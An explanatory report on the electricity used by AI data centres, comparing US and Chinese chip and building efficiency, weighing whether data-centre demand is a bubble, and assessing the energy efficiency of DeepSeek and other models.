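# Energy competition in AI between the United States and China, and whether data-centre demand is a bubble

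## What do energy, efficiency and "bubble" mean for AI data centres?

A data centre is a building that houses computers and the equipment that powers and cools them. In an AI data centre, most of the computing happens on accelerators, which are chips such as Nvidia's GPUs or Huawei's Ascends that carry out many calculations at once. These chips are used for training, which creates a model by running large amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, and for inference, which runs the finished model for users.

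AI data centres use a lot of electricity, which has made power supply part of the competition between the United States and China over AI. The United States has far more advanced chips, while China uses about two and a half times as much electricity and adds supply much faster. Whether one advantage can make up for lacking the other depends on how much computing a country gets from each unit of electricity. It is also uncertain whether the demand will last, and the word "bubble" can confuse that discussion because people use it for at least three different claims.

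### From the grid connection to the chip

Power is the rate at which a data centre uses electricity, in watts. Energy is the amount it uses over time, in watt-hours. A data centre that draws one gigawatt (GW, a billion watts) all year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh), because a year has 8,760 hours. Generating capacity is the most a plant can produce at once, and actual output is lower. A 1 GW solar farm that averages a fifth of its capacity produces about 1.75 TWh a year, so matching the data centre's use would take five such farms, plus storage for the nights.

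A "1 GW data centre" in a headline may well use half that power on average. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, put the world's installed data-centre capacity at 114 GW in 2025. According to the IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026), those sites ran at 48% of capacity on average, or about 55 GW. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study, estimates that American data centres use around half of the grid connection capacity they request, because operators keep a reserve for failures and maintenance.

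Electricity reaches a large site at medium or high voltage, and transformers lower the voltage. The current then passes through an uninterruptible power supply, usually a bank of batteries, which evens out the flow and carries the load for the short time that backup generators need to start. Rectifiers turn the grid's alternating current into the direct current that electronics need, and further converters bring it down to roughly one volt at the chip. Every step loses some energy as heat. (New AI sites are shifting to high-voltage direct current inside the building, which can remove some of these steps.)

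The chips turn nearly all the electricity they receive into heat, and the cooling system uses more electricity to remove it. AI makes cooling harder by concentrating the heat in less space. *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* (Huang, Deb and Zareipour, 2026) reports that a rack, the cabinet that holds the servers, draws 7–10 kilowatts in a traditional data centre and 30–100 kilowatts in an AI one. The IEA expects that by 2027 a single advanced rack could have the same peak demand as 65 households. Operators increasingly cool such dense racks with liquid, which absorbs far more heat than the same volume of air.

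Power usage effectiveness (PUE) measures this overhead. It is a site's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses, so the ideal is 1.0. Smith and colleagues model an average PUE of 1.145 for American facilities that serve AI equipment. The IEA's figure for data centres of all kinds worldwide is 1.38.

Training and inference also load the grid differently. Huang and colleagues describe training as a high, steady load with sudden drops when the computers pause to save their progress. Inference load rises and falls with users' daily activity, with short bursts on top. An AI site's load can swing by more than half its rated capacity within a second, which is one reason operators install more batteries than they need for outages.

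### How much computing a gigawatt buys

One relation connects electricity to computing:

**useful computing = (site power ÷ PUE) × performance per watt × share of peak performance achieved**

Performance per watt is the maximum number of calculations per second that the equipment can do for each watt it draws. The last term is the fraction of that maximum that real work achieves.

A site that draws 1 GW at a PUE of 1.145 delivers 873 MW to its computing equipment. If we assume, in round numbers, that the equipment has a peak of one trillion calculations per second per watt and achieves 40% of it, the site performs about 3.5 × 10²⁰ useful calculations per second. At the world-average PUE of 1.38, the equipment would receive only 725 MW, and the site would perform 17% fewer calculations per second.

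Performance per watt has much more room to improve than PUE. Lowering PUE to 1.0, the best possible value, would add 14.5% to this site's computing. The IEA estimates that leading AI chips have improved their performance per watt by roughly 30–40% a year over the past decade, so half a year of chip progress adds about as much. A country whose chips deliver half the performance per watt needs twice the power for the same computing, and enough chips to use that power.

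### Why the same work can take different amounts of energy

The share of peak performance is the hardest term to observe from outside. A chip can be in use all day and still complete only a fraction of its rated calculations, because it spends much of that time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Operators can reduce the waiting by processing many users' requests together, so that each read from memory serves more requests. They can also store the model's numbers at lower precision, which leaves less data to move.

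Servers also waste energy when idle. The IEA models a server's average draw as its idle power plus an amount that rises in proportion to its load. Smith and colleagues assume that an idle AI server draws 20% of its rated power, that training servers average an 80% load, and that inference servers reach only 20% by 2030 because operators must size them for the busiest hours. Using these numbers in the IEA's formula, with rated power as the maximum, a training server draws 84% of its maximum power to do 80% of its maximum work, while an inference server draws 36% to do 20%. On identical hardware, each calculation therefore takes 1.7 times as much energy on the inference server as on the training server. Some industry experts told the Berkeley group that idle power could be as high as 50% of the rating, which would raise the ratio to about 2.7. There are few published measurements that would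 settle the idle-power figure.

Language models read and write text in tokens, units that are often part of a word. Energy per token is a common measure of efficiency, but it leaves out how many tokens a model uses for a task, which varies enormously between models. According to the IEA, the chips running DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a mid-sized open model, use 0.05 watt-hours (Wh) of electricity for a text answer with step-by-step reasoning switched off and 7.6 Wh with it switched on. This 150-fold difference comes mostly from the extra tokens.

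Two invented systems show how the rankings can flip:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per 1,000 tokens | 0.2 Wh | 0.5 Wh |
| Tokens per finished task | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Energy per task | 2 Wh | 1 Wh |
| Price per task | 10 cents | 2 cents |
| Energy per dollar of revenue | 20 Wh | 50 Wh |

Suppose system A uses less energy than system B per token and per dollar of revenue, but more per task. Energy per dollar depends on pricing as well as engineering, so a company can improve it just by raising prices, though it still matters to investors. Energy per task is a better guide to how much electricity a given amount of work will need, provided that both systems do the task equally well.

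### How much electricity data centres use now

By the IEA's count, data centres used 485 TWh in 2025. The United States and China together accounted for 70% of it.

| 2025 | Data-centre use | Growth on 2024 | Share of all electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 485 TWh | 17% | 1.5% |
| United States | 224 TWh | 22% | 5.3% |
| China | 117 TWh | 15% | 1.1% |

The American share uses the US government's total of 4,195 TWh, which appears in Energy Connects' *Record US power demand brings AI-energy nexus into sharp focus*. The Chinese share uses the official total of 10,368 TWh from S&P Global's *China's 2025 power consumption tops 10 trillion kWh for first time*. (On the IEA's narrower measure of Chinese demand, the share is 1.2%.)

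Data centres' share of electricity demand growth differs more between the two countries than their share of total demand. In the United States, they accounted for about half of the increase in demand in 2025, according to the IEA. China's total demand rose by 5.1%, or about 460 TWh, which is nearly as much as all the world's data centres used that year. Chinese data centres contributed about 15 TWh of that increase, or roughly 3%.

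All of these figures are modelled estimates, not totals from electricity meters. The IEA and the Berkeley group both estimate how many servers are running from shipments of servers and chips and an assumed lifetime for the machines. They multiply that number by an assumed average power draw, add storage and network equipment, and multiply by PUE. The weak points are the assumptions about lifetime, idle power and load. The estimates for China have a further weakness, because the IEA applies American estimates of server lifetimes and utilisation rates to every country. If Chinese servers stand idle more often than American ones, its method would not detect the difference.

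Other estimates differ widely. Smith and colleagues estimate that US data centres used 192 TWh in 2024 and that this grew by 22% in 2025, which implies about 234 TWh. Crosier, Onghai and Sircar (2026), in *AI for AI*, give more than 200 TWh. The International Data Center Authority, a think tank, estimates 256 TWh for the United States and 74 TWh for China, according to E&E News' *Data centers' global power consumption jumps 17%*. The Energy Institute's US figure is nearly 313 TWh, as McCarthy reported for the news site Canary Media. The Institute's data come from S&P Global, which bases its estimates on data centres' installed capacity and an assumed rate of use. Much of the gap between the Energy Institute's figure and the IEA's arises because only the former includes cryptocurrency mining, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?*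 (2026). For China, Carbon Brief's *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres* gives estimates from around 100 to 200 TWh. The US figure is therefore uncertain by about half, and the Chinese figure by more than a factor of two. By every estimate, though, data centres use a much larger share of electricity in the United States than in China.

AI's share of data-centre electricity is even harder to measure. The IEA classes some whole facilities as AI-focused and attributes 155 TWh to them in 2025, up 50% in a year. But AI also runs in ordinary data centres, sometimes on servers without accelerators, and AI-focused facilities also contain conventional equipment. The estimated share therefore depends on what is counted. For 2024, AI-focused facilities account for about a quarter of data-centre electricity, while an earlier IEA estimate for accelerated servers alone, cited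 by Huang and colleagues, is about 15%.

In 2025, Google reported that a median text prompt to its Gemini model used 0.24 Wh. The IEA assumed a higher figure of 1 Wh per query and calculated that ten billion queries a day, roughly the number of internet searches worldwide, would use less than 4 TWh a year. Most of the electricity used by AI data centres must therefore go to other uses, such as training, video, or agents that work through long tasks on their own. The companies that publish energy per query have not said how they will divide their planned capacity among these uses.

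### Three claims behind the word "bubble"

Someone who calls the AI build-out a bubble may be making any of three claims, each of which can be true while the other two are false. They may mean that data centres will use less electricity than current forecasts predict, that the data centres will not earn back their cost, or that share prices are higher than the companies' earnings can support.

Electricity demand forecasts could prove too high even if investments in data centres pay off, as Texas shows. By January 2026, large users, mostly data centres, had asked the state's grid operator for more than 230 GW of connections, while the system's record peak demand was 85 GW. Many of those projects will never be built. If developers built 20 GW and every site found paying customers, a forecast based on the connection requests would be far too high, but investors would still have done well. Faster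 efficiency gains could have the same effect, because the same paid work would need less electricity.

A data centre can be a bad investment and still use as much electricity as forecast. At the IEA's figure of $40,000–50,000 per kilowatt for cutting-edge sites, a 1 GW data centre costs $40–50 billion. Recovering that over five years, the working life that Smith and colleagues assume for AI servers, takes at least $8 billion a year, though the building itself lasts longer. Electricity, at an assumed $60 per megawatt-hour, costs about $0.5 billion a year. If competition cuts prices until the site brings in only $3 billion a year after its other running costs, the owner will never recover the investment. But the owner is still better off keeping the machines on, because switching them off would save $0.5 billion a year in electricity and lose $3 billion in income. The owner's shares were not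 necessarily overpriced either, since buyers may have expected the loss.

Share prices can also be too high for a sound business. A company whose data centres are full and earn a good return can still be a poor investment at a price that is justified only if its profits triple. Share prices can also fall while construction continues. The "neo-clouds", newer companies that rent out AI computing, gained about $500 billion in market value between March and October 2025 and had lost almost all of it by February 2026. Over the same months, the largest builders raised their planned capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as chips and buildings) for 2026 by 75%, to $715 billion. The fall in neo-cloud shares doesn't prove that the October prices were wrong.

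Over a longer period, a decline in one of the three can cause declines in the others through finance. The IEA expects the big technology companies to spend almost all their operating cash flow on capital investment in 2026, so they increasingly borrow. If lenders and shareholders lose confidence, companies will cancel sites they have not yet started, and the electricity demand forecast for those sites will not occur, even where customers would have paid for the computing.

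## Whose chips and buildings do more computing per unit of electricity?

American AI systems do far more computing per unit of electricity than Chinese ones, and nearly all of the difference comes from the chips. In 2025, Nvidia's leading system could do about 2.3 times as many calculations per watt as the leading system from Huawei, China's top designer of AI chips. For their 2026 systems, the rated ratio is about 4 in 16-bit arithmetic and more than 9 in the 8-bit arithmetic that AI increasingly uses. Differences in efficiency between buildings are about 10 or 20%. Most of the public evidence on Huawei's efficiency comes from the company's own specifications.

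### What sets a chip's performance per watt

A chip calculates by switching billions of transistors on and off. Each switch moves a small electrical charge, and the energy it takes grows with the charge and the voltage. Smaller transistors need less charge and sit closer together, which shortens the wires between them. A manufacturer that can print transistors more densely can therefore cut a chip's power, fit in more calculations, or do some of both. The research group Epoch AI puts Nvidia's newest chip, Rubin, at about 224 million transistors per square millimetre, against 113 million for the best process in mass production in China.

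The number format matters at least as much. A circuit that multiplies 8-bit numbers is much smaller than one that multiplies 16-bit numbers, and it needs half as much data. According to Nvidia's specifications, a Rubin GPU peaks at 4 PFLOPS (quadrillion calculations per second) with 16-bit numbers, 17.5 with 8-bit and 35 with 4-bit. Lower precision can make a model's answers worse, so developers use it where they can tolerate the loss. A fair comparison of two chips has to use the same format for both.

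Fetching a number from memory takes many times more energy than multiplying it. Leading AI chips therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips right beside the processor and connected to it by thousands of short wires. Memory speed matters most when a language model generates text, because the chip has to read the model's weights again for each new token.

Large models also need many chips at once, and the links between chips use energy. Copper cables are efficient over a metre or two. Over longer distances, designers use optical fibre, which requires a device at each end to convert electrical signals to light and back.

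### How export controls hold Huawei back

The United States restricts sales to China of the most advanced lithography machines, which print the patterns on chips. SMIC, the leading Chinese chip manufacturer, has to use older machines and print its finest patterns in several passes, which slows production and increases the risk of errors. Epoch AI expects this to keep SMIC at the equivalent of a 5-nanometre process until at least the end of the decade. Taiwan's TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, should keep its roughly twofold lead in transistor density until then.

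The controls have covered HBM since December 2024, and Chinese HBM lags the frontier by two generations. Huawei has responded by splitting its current chip, the Ascend 950, into two versions. The 950PR probably uses a slower and more easily available type of memory, with a bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second (TB/s). Huawei designed it for processing a user's prompt, which involves a lot of calculation for each number read. The 950DT has HBM that delivers 4 TB/s and is better suited to writing the answer. Nvidia's Blackwell chips reach 8 TB/s and Rubin 19.2 TB/s. (The HBM shortage also limits how many chips Huawei can make.)

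### The 2025 comparison

Huawei's main system in 2025 was the CloudMatrix 384, which connects 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 fits 72 Blackwell GPUs into one rack. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the Huawei system's peak at 300 PFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic, almost double the Nvidia rack's. Huawei achieved this by using five times as many chips, each about a third as fast.

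With commonly cited power figures of 559 kW and 145 kW, the efficiencies are:

- CloudMatrix 384: 300 PFLOPS ÷ 559 kW = 0.54 PFLOPS per kW
- GB200 NVL72: 180 PFLOPS ÷ 145 kW = 1.24 PFLOPS per kW

Huawei's system uses 2.3 times as much power per unit of computing as Nvidia's rack. SemiAnalysis gives the ratio as 2.6 in its headline and 2.5 in its text. The 2.5 comes from its estimate that Huawei's system needs 4.1 times the power for about 1.67 times the computing, which implies that the Nvidia rack draws about 136 kW. If the rack drew 129 kW, the ratio would be 2.6. The ratios most likely differ because people use different power figures for the same Nvidia rack, whose typical draw is lower than the maximum its supply must cover.

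The gap was smaller for memory. Patel and colleagues found that Huawei's system used 1.9 times as much power per unit of memory bandwidth and 1.2 times as much per unit of memory capacity.

### The 2026 systems

Huawei now sells the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which consists of cabinets that each hold 64 Ascend 950DT chips. Huawei says each cabinet uses about 100 kW. Nvidia's current system is the Vera Rubin NVL72. Nvidia's specification page doesn't list the rack's power, but the trade site Hashrate Index gives about 190 kW in an efficient mode and 230 kW in a high-performance mode. *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell*, a guide from the server maker 2CRSi, gives a similar range. This table uses 230 kW because the rack is unlikely to reach its peak ratings in the efficient mode.

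| Peak per kilowatt | Atlas 950 cabinet | Vera Rubin NVL72 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 0.31 PFLOPS | 1.25 PFLOPS | 4.0 |
| 8-bit | 0.59 PFLOPS | 5.5 PFLOPS | 9.3 |
| 4-bit | 1.14 PFLOPS | 11.0 PFLOPS | 9.6 |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.6 TB/s | 6.1 TB/s | 2.4 |

For work that depends mainly on memory speed, such as writing long answers, the ratio of 2.4 may be a better guide than the ratio of 9.

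Neither Nvidia nor Huawei has improved its 16-bit efficiency. Nvidia's Rubin gets about as much 16-bit computing from a kilowatt as the GB200 did, so its gains must come from lower-precision arithmetic, faster memory and better links. Huawei's newer system gets less 16-bit computing from a kilowatt than its CloudMatrix 384 did. This may be partly because Huawei made the processor dies about 40% smaller. Epoch AI thinks it did so to get more working chips from each silicon wafer.

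Huawei's 100 kW figure could also be the cabinet's maximum draw, with typical use well below it. But the cabinet would have to draw only 58 kW to match the CloudMatrix 384's 16-bit computing per kilowatt. An air-cooled Huawei server with eight of the same chips has a stated maximum of 14.5 kW. At that power, it delivers 0.44 PFLOPS per kW in 8-bit arithmetic, less than the cabinet does.

Nvidia released Blackwell Ultra between the GB200 and Rubin. Epoch AI gives the B300, a Blackwell Ultra chip, a 4-bit peak of 13.5 PFLOPS, nearly seven times the Ascend 950's 2 PFLOPS. The B300 also draws more power, so its advantage per watt is smaller.

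### Why peak figures can mislead

Nvidia advertises 3,600 PFLOPS of 4-bit inference for the Rubin rack, but a footnote marks this as a "sparse" figure, which assumes that the chip can skip some calculations that involve zeros. The "dense" figure, which assumes no skipping, is 2,520 PFLOPS. Comparing Nvidia's sparse figure with Huawei's dense one would inflate Nvidia's lead by 43%.

Computing totals for whole sites need similar care. Nvidia says that a 100 MW data centre can hold 40,000 Rubin GPUs, and it counts every chip at its full rating when it quotes the site's computing. But at 230 kW per rack and a PUE of 1.1, 100 MW would run only about 28,500 GPUs at full power. The other 11,500 or so, an extra 40%, can probably be added because software moves power between chips as their needs change. Nvidia claims in *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency*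 that this software makes room for up to 40% more GPUs. This could well raise a site's real output, but the GPUs could not all run at their peak at the same time.

### What Huawei gains and loses by linking many weaker chips

In 2025, Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said the company aimed to meet demand for computing with large linked systems, built on the manufacturing processes available in mainland China. A system of slow chips can still be fast if it has enough of them and they work together well.

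The benefit is greatest for mixture-of-experts models, which contain many specialised sub-networks and send each token to only a few of them. A large system can spread these "experts" over more chips, so each chip has less to store and read. The messages between chips are mostly tiny, so how much data each link can carry per second matters less than how quickly a chip can send and receive each message.

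The optical links use extra power, but they explain only a small part of the 2025 gap. The CloudMatrix 384 needed 6,912 optical transceivers. If each drew about 6 watts, together they used roughly 40 kW, or 7% of the system's power. Removing them would have narrowed Nvidia's lead only from 2.3 times to about 2.1 times.

Huawei's next system, the Ascend 960 SuperPoD, should reduce this electricity use. It uses "near-packaged optics", which convert signals to light within a few centimetres of the chip, according to 董 and 白 (2026), in *华为发布新一代AI算力基础设施*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports that the system has 4,096 chips and provides 8,000 PFLOPS of 8-bit computing. Huawei says 5,500 of the new optical units replace tens of thousands of conventional modules and save over 550 kW.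 TechNode reports 40,000 modules, while 董 (2026), in *华为全联接大会：昇腾960超节点正式发布！新款AI芯片将提前9个月推出*, reports 48,000, which fits the units' stated capacity better.

The saving is about 134 watts per chip. An Ascend 950 and its share of the cabinet use about 1.6 kW, so the saving would be roughly 8%, or less if the faster chip draws more power. The systems are due in the second half of 2027. Nvidia is making the same kind of change. In its account of the Rubin launch, it claims that the optics built into its new switches use a fifth of the power of plug-in modules.

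Idle chips may waste more energy than the optics use. Inside an Nvidia rack, every GPU can communicate with the others at full speed at once. Huawei managed this with 384 chips, but Epoch AI says the company can't do so with thousands. Huawei's larger design links 64 chips in each cabinet, 16 cabinets in each group, and eight groups in all, so distant chips share connections that can become congested. Huawei hasn't published measurements of how much this slows the system.

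The extra energy used because of congestion depends on how much power the chips draw while they wait. Suppose congestion lowers the share of time the chips spend computing from 60% to 40%. If idle equipment draws 20% of its maximum power, as the Berkeley group assumes, each calculation takes 15% more energy. If it draws 50%, as some industry experts suggested, each calculation takes 31% more.

Huawei has also sold smaller systems than it first announced. In 2025 it presented an Atlas 950 SuperPoD with 8,192 chips and a successor with 15,488. Its product page now lists a maximum of 1,024, and the successor it launched in September 2026 has 4,096. Smaller systems should have less trouble with congestion, but they give up some of the advantage Huawei was counting on.

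### Tests on real workloads

Rubin is often said to deliver 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as Blackwell. Epoch AI attributes this figure to Nvidia, but it comes from Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in another SemiAnalysis report, *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*. They compared their own tests of Blackwell with the cloud company CoreWeave's results for Rubin, which they had not verified. Nvidia claims a gain of up to 10 times.

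CoreWeave ran DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model, on a pre-production Rubin rack. Each request had about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 tokens of output. Rubin's lead over Blackwell Ultra depended on how fast each user received the answer:

| Speed for each user | Rubin's output per megawatt, relative to Blackwell Ultra |
|---|---|
| Up to 100 tokens per second | about 2 times |
| About 200 tokens per second | about 4 times |
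| 300 tokens per second | 5.4 times |

To answer each user faster, a system has to process fewer requests together, which makes it less efficient. Rubin's faster memory reduces that loss. Blackwell Ultra is at the limit of what it can do at 300 tokens per second per user, which inflates the ratio between the two systems. At that speed, Rubin produced 96,446 tokens per second per megawatt, or about 2.9 Wh per 1,000 output tokens.

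The tenfold figure comes from the same test, but it compares Rubin with a GB200 running 2025 software. CoreWeave says it turned on all the major optimisations for both systems. That is a reasonable way to compare two new products, but someone buying in 2026 would run the GB200 with newer software and see a smaller difference.

Results also vary with the AI model. Using SemiAnalysis's public benchmark, Nvidia reports that Blackwell Ultra delivers up to 25 times the performance per watt of its older Hopper chips on DeepSeek V4 Pro, but only up to 10 times on Kimi K2.6. IT Brief New Zealand reported that Nvidia's figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro falls to 15 times for coding agents, which handle much longer inputs. Software also matters a great deal. Nvidia says performance per watt on DeepSeek V4 improved by up to five times in one month.

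There is much less evidence for Ascend chips. Huawei claims that the 950PR has 2.87 times the inference performance of Nvidia's H20, according to Uko (2026) in *China’s Huawei to enter South Korean AI chip market*. But Nvidia weakened the H20 to comply with export rules, and Huawei's claim is about speed and includes no power figure. Epoch AI considers the evidence from Ascend systems in commercial use too limited to conclude that Huawei's system design makes up for its weaker chips.

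Huawei's programming tools are years behind Nvidia's, and when DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site. The gap in real efficiency between Ascend and Nvidia chips is therefore probably wider than the gap in their ratings. This could change, because Chinese developers who can't buy enough Nvidia chips have a strong reason to help improve Huawei's software.

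### Will the gap narrow?

Huawei plans to double performance with each of its next two chips, the Ascend 960 and the Ascend 970, which is due in 2028. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to raise transistor density by only about 20%, so most of the improvement has to come from putting more silicon into each chip, which increases power use. Better circuit design, lower precision and faster memory can still raise performance per watt, but it is unlikely to double with each chip.

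Nvidia's next generation, Feynman, is also due in 2028. Epoch AI expects it to stack layers of processor circuits made with a 1.6-nanometre process. Huawei has its own stacking technique, LogicFolding, but the first Ascend chip to use it isn't due until 2030. Stacking shortens the wires inside a chip, which saves energy, but makes heat harder to remove.

### How much the buildings matter

China regulates PUE more directly than the United States does. A 2024 government plan called for a national average below 1.5 by the end of 2025, with limits of 1.25 for new large data centres and 1.2 for those in the national hubs, where the government wants to concentrate construction. Alibaba reported an average of about 1.2 for the data centres it built itself. Google reported 1.09 for 2024, and the Berkeley group estimates 1.145 for American AI facilities. The best American operators appear to have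 a lead of around 10%, though companies calculate these averages themselves and may leave out sites they rent.

Climate explains some of the variation. In cool places such as Inner Mongolia, outside air can do most of the cooling for much of the year, while sites in hot, humid Guangdong need to run chillers far more often. The same is true of cool and hot parts of the United States. Location matters less for newer equipment, which tolerates warmer cooling water. Rubin can use water at 45°C, and outside air can cool water to that temperature in many climates. Nvidia's *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt* gives a PUE of 1.25 for Blackwell systems and 1.1 for Rubin.

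Even a perfect building can't make up for a twofold gap between chips. Suppose that an American chip does twice as much computing per watt as a Chinese one:

| PUE of Chinese site | PUE of American site | American lead per unit of electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.145 | 2.1 times |
| 1.1 | 1.25 | 1.8 times |
| 1.0 | 1.38 | 1.4 times |

The last row compares an impossibly efficient Chinese site with an American site at the world average. The American site still does 45% more computing with the same electricity. The gap would close only if the American site's PUE were twice as high as the Chinese site's.

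PUE also misses some wasted electricity. Fans inside a server count as computing equipment, so replacing them with liquid cooling can save electricity without improving a site's PUE. Huawei's air-cooled server is rated at 1.8 kW per chip and its mostly liquid-cooled cabinet at 1.6 kW, and fans may account for part of the difference. *Tokens per watt* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Huawei now promotes "tokens per watt" as a broader measure. (A watt is already a rate, so the measure should be tokens per second per watt, or tokens per watt-hour.) Huawei's new data-centre design combines liquid cooling with batteries that absorb swings in demand, and it schedules computing and electricity together.

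Operators can save more electricity by running chips below their maximum power, because the last bit of speed takes a disproportionate amount of power. Nvidia claims that a 500 MW site can run up to 30% more GPUs within the same power limit this way. This suits American companies that can buy more chips than they can power. A Chinese company with spare electricity and too few chips has more reason to run each chip at full speed, even though that lowers performance per watt.

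## Are Chinese AI models more energy-efficient than American ones?

Some of the most efficient AI models are Chinese, but there is no good evidence that Chinese models as a group use less energy than American ones. DeepSeek published the methods behind its reputation for efficiency, and American developers use most of them too. Among the models outsiders can measure, efficiency varies enormously within each country, and neither country has a consistent lead. Outsiders can't measure the strongest American models, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't release them for others to run.

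### How DeepSeek cut the cost of each token

An ordinary "dense" language model uses all of its parameters, the numbers it learned in training, for every token. DeepSeek uses mixture-of-experts designs instead. According to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, because it selects eight of 256 experts. A dense model of the same size would need about 18 times as many calculations per token.

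The saving in electricity is smaller, because the chips still have to store all the experts and read the ones that other users' tokens need. In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this for Alibaba's Qwen 3 models on Nvidia's B200 chips, as part of ML.ENERGY, a project at the University of Michigan. A model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, used 3.6 times less energy per token than a dense model with 32 billion. But a model with 235 billion parameters, 22 billion of them active, used more energy than the dense one because it needed more chips.

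DeepSeek has also shrunk the memory each conversation uses. To write a new token, a model reads stored data about the earlier ones, known as the KV cache. In long conversations, this data fills a chip's memory, so the chip can process fewer requests together and each token takes more energy. DeepSeek-V3 compresses the cache by up to 93.3%. The V4 models also merge the entries for neighbouring tokens, and some of their layers use "sparse attention", which reads only the most relevant entries. In a conversation of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of the calculations per token and 10% of the cache that V3.2 needed, according to DeepSeek's own report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

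*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's September 2026 model uses 890 bytes per token for its main cache, a quarter of what V4-Flash uses. A million tokens therefore take up about 0.9 gigabytes. With DeepSeek's first model, they would take up 389 gigabytes, enough to fill the memory of almost five H100 chips. The new model also activates 8 billion parameters per token when it reads and 16 billion when it writes, which suits AI agents because they read far more than they write.

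Low-precision arithmetic saves less energy. DeepSeek trained V3 partly with 8-bit numbers and stores the experts of its V4 models in 4-bit form. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (Yang and Armour, 2026) compared 28 pairs of 8-bit and 16-bit models. On busy servers, the 8-bit versions used 27% less energy, with no measurable loss in their scores. But when Chung and colleagues processed only 8 to 16 requests together, 8-bit models used 13–56% more energy, partly because converting the numbers takes extra work.

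DeepSeek's engineers also tailored their code to the chips they could get. They ran V3 on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for China with slower links between chips. Their software splits the work into small batches, so the chips calculate on one batch while the data for another is in transit. The fivefold gain Nvidia claims to have made on DeepSeek V4 in one month also came from software, so this kind of tuning is not unique to China.

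American developers have adopted mixture-of-experts designs just as thoroughly. Yang and Armour list the parameters of many open models, and Dubach (2026), in *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code*, gives those of Inkling, from the American company Thinking Machines Lab:

| Model | Developer | Total parameters | Active per token | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek (China) | 1,600 billion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
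| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek (China) | 284 billion | 13 billion | 4.6% |
| Inkling | Thinking Machines Lab (US) | 975 billion | 41 billion | 4.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta (US) | 400 billion | 17 billion | 4.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI (US) | 117 billion | 5.1 billion | 4.4% |

OpenAI stores the experts of gpt-oss in 4-bit form, and Nvidia publishes 4-bit versions of its Nemotron models. Nvidia also reduced memory use in Nemotron Nano 2 by replacing many attention layers with a type of layer whose memory doesn't grow with the length of the text. DeepSeek may well lead in compressing the cache, but it's impossible to know without seeing the designs of the leading closed models.

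### How much energy did training DeepSeek-V3 take?

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a total of 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800 chips. Each can draw about 0.7 kW, so the chips used at most:

**2.788 million hours × 0.7 kW = 1.95 million kWh, or about 2 GWh**

Chung and colleagues put accelerators' share of a data centre's electricity use at 50–70%, which would bring the total to 2.8–3.9 GWh. A 1 GW data centre at full power uses that much in less than four hours.

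DeepSeek's GPU-hour figure for V3 is plausible. Training takes roughly six calculations per active parameter for each token, so training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses general formulas to predict about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to DeepSeek's figure, and concludes that the design still follows the known scaling laws. By the same rule, V4-Pro's main training run, with 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens, took about three times as many calculations as V3's. It would have used about 5.5 GWh on the same chips at the same efficiency.

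The main training run took 2.664 million of V3's total GPU hours, extending the length of text it could handle took 119,000, and the final stage that makes a model useful as an assistant took 5,000. The total leaves out the experiments that led to the design, any failed runs, the later training that produced the R1 reasoning model, and all the electricity used to serve customers. For some models, experiments take more energy than the final run, so the omissions could be larger than the published figure.

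DeepSeek multiplied the GPU-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per hour to get a cost of $5.6 million, the number that alarmed investors in January 2025. This figure isn't comparable to an American company's research budget, which pays for salaries, failed experiments and the chips for many models. DeepSeek has those costs too, but the figure excludes them. A fair comparison would need the GPU-hours of the final training run for an American model of similar ability, and the leading American companies don't publish those for their best models.

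### Why a cheap token can lead to an expensive answer

Energy per token is only one part of the energy needed to solve a task:

**energy per solved task = energy per token × tokens per attempt ÷ share of attempts that succeed**

Chung and colleagues ran the dense Qwen 3 model on one B200 in two ways, for ordinary chat and for graduate-level science questions with reasoning switched on. (A watt-hour is 3,600 joules.)

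| | Chat | Science questions with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 627 tokens | 7,035 tokens |
| Energy per token | 0.15 joules | 0.31 joules |
| Energy per answer | 95 joules (0.03 Wh) | 2,192 joules (0.61 Wh) |

The reasoning answers were 11 times as long as the chat answers. Each token also took twice as much energy, because long answers need more memory and the chip could handle only 128 of them at once, compared with 512 chat answers.

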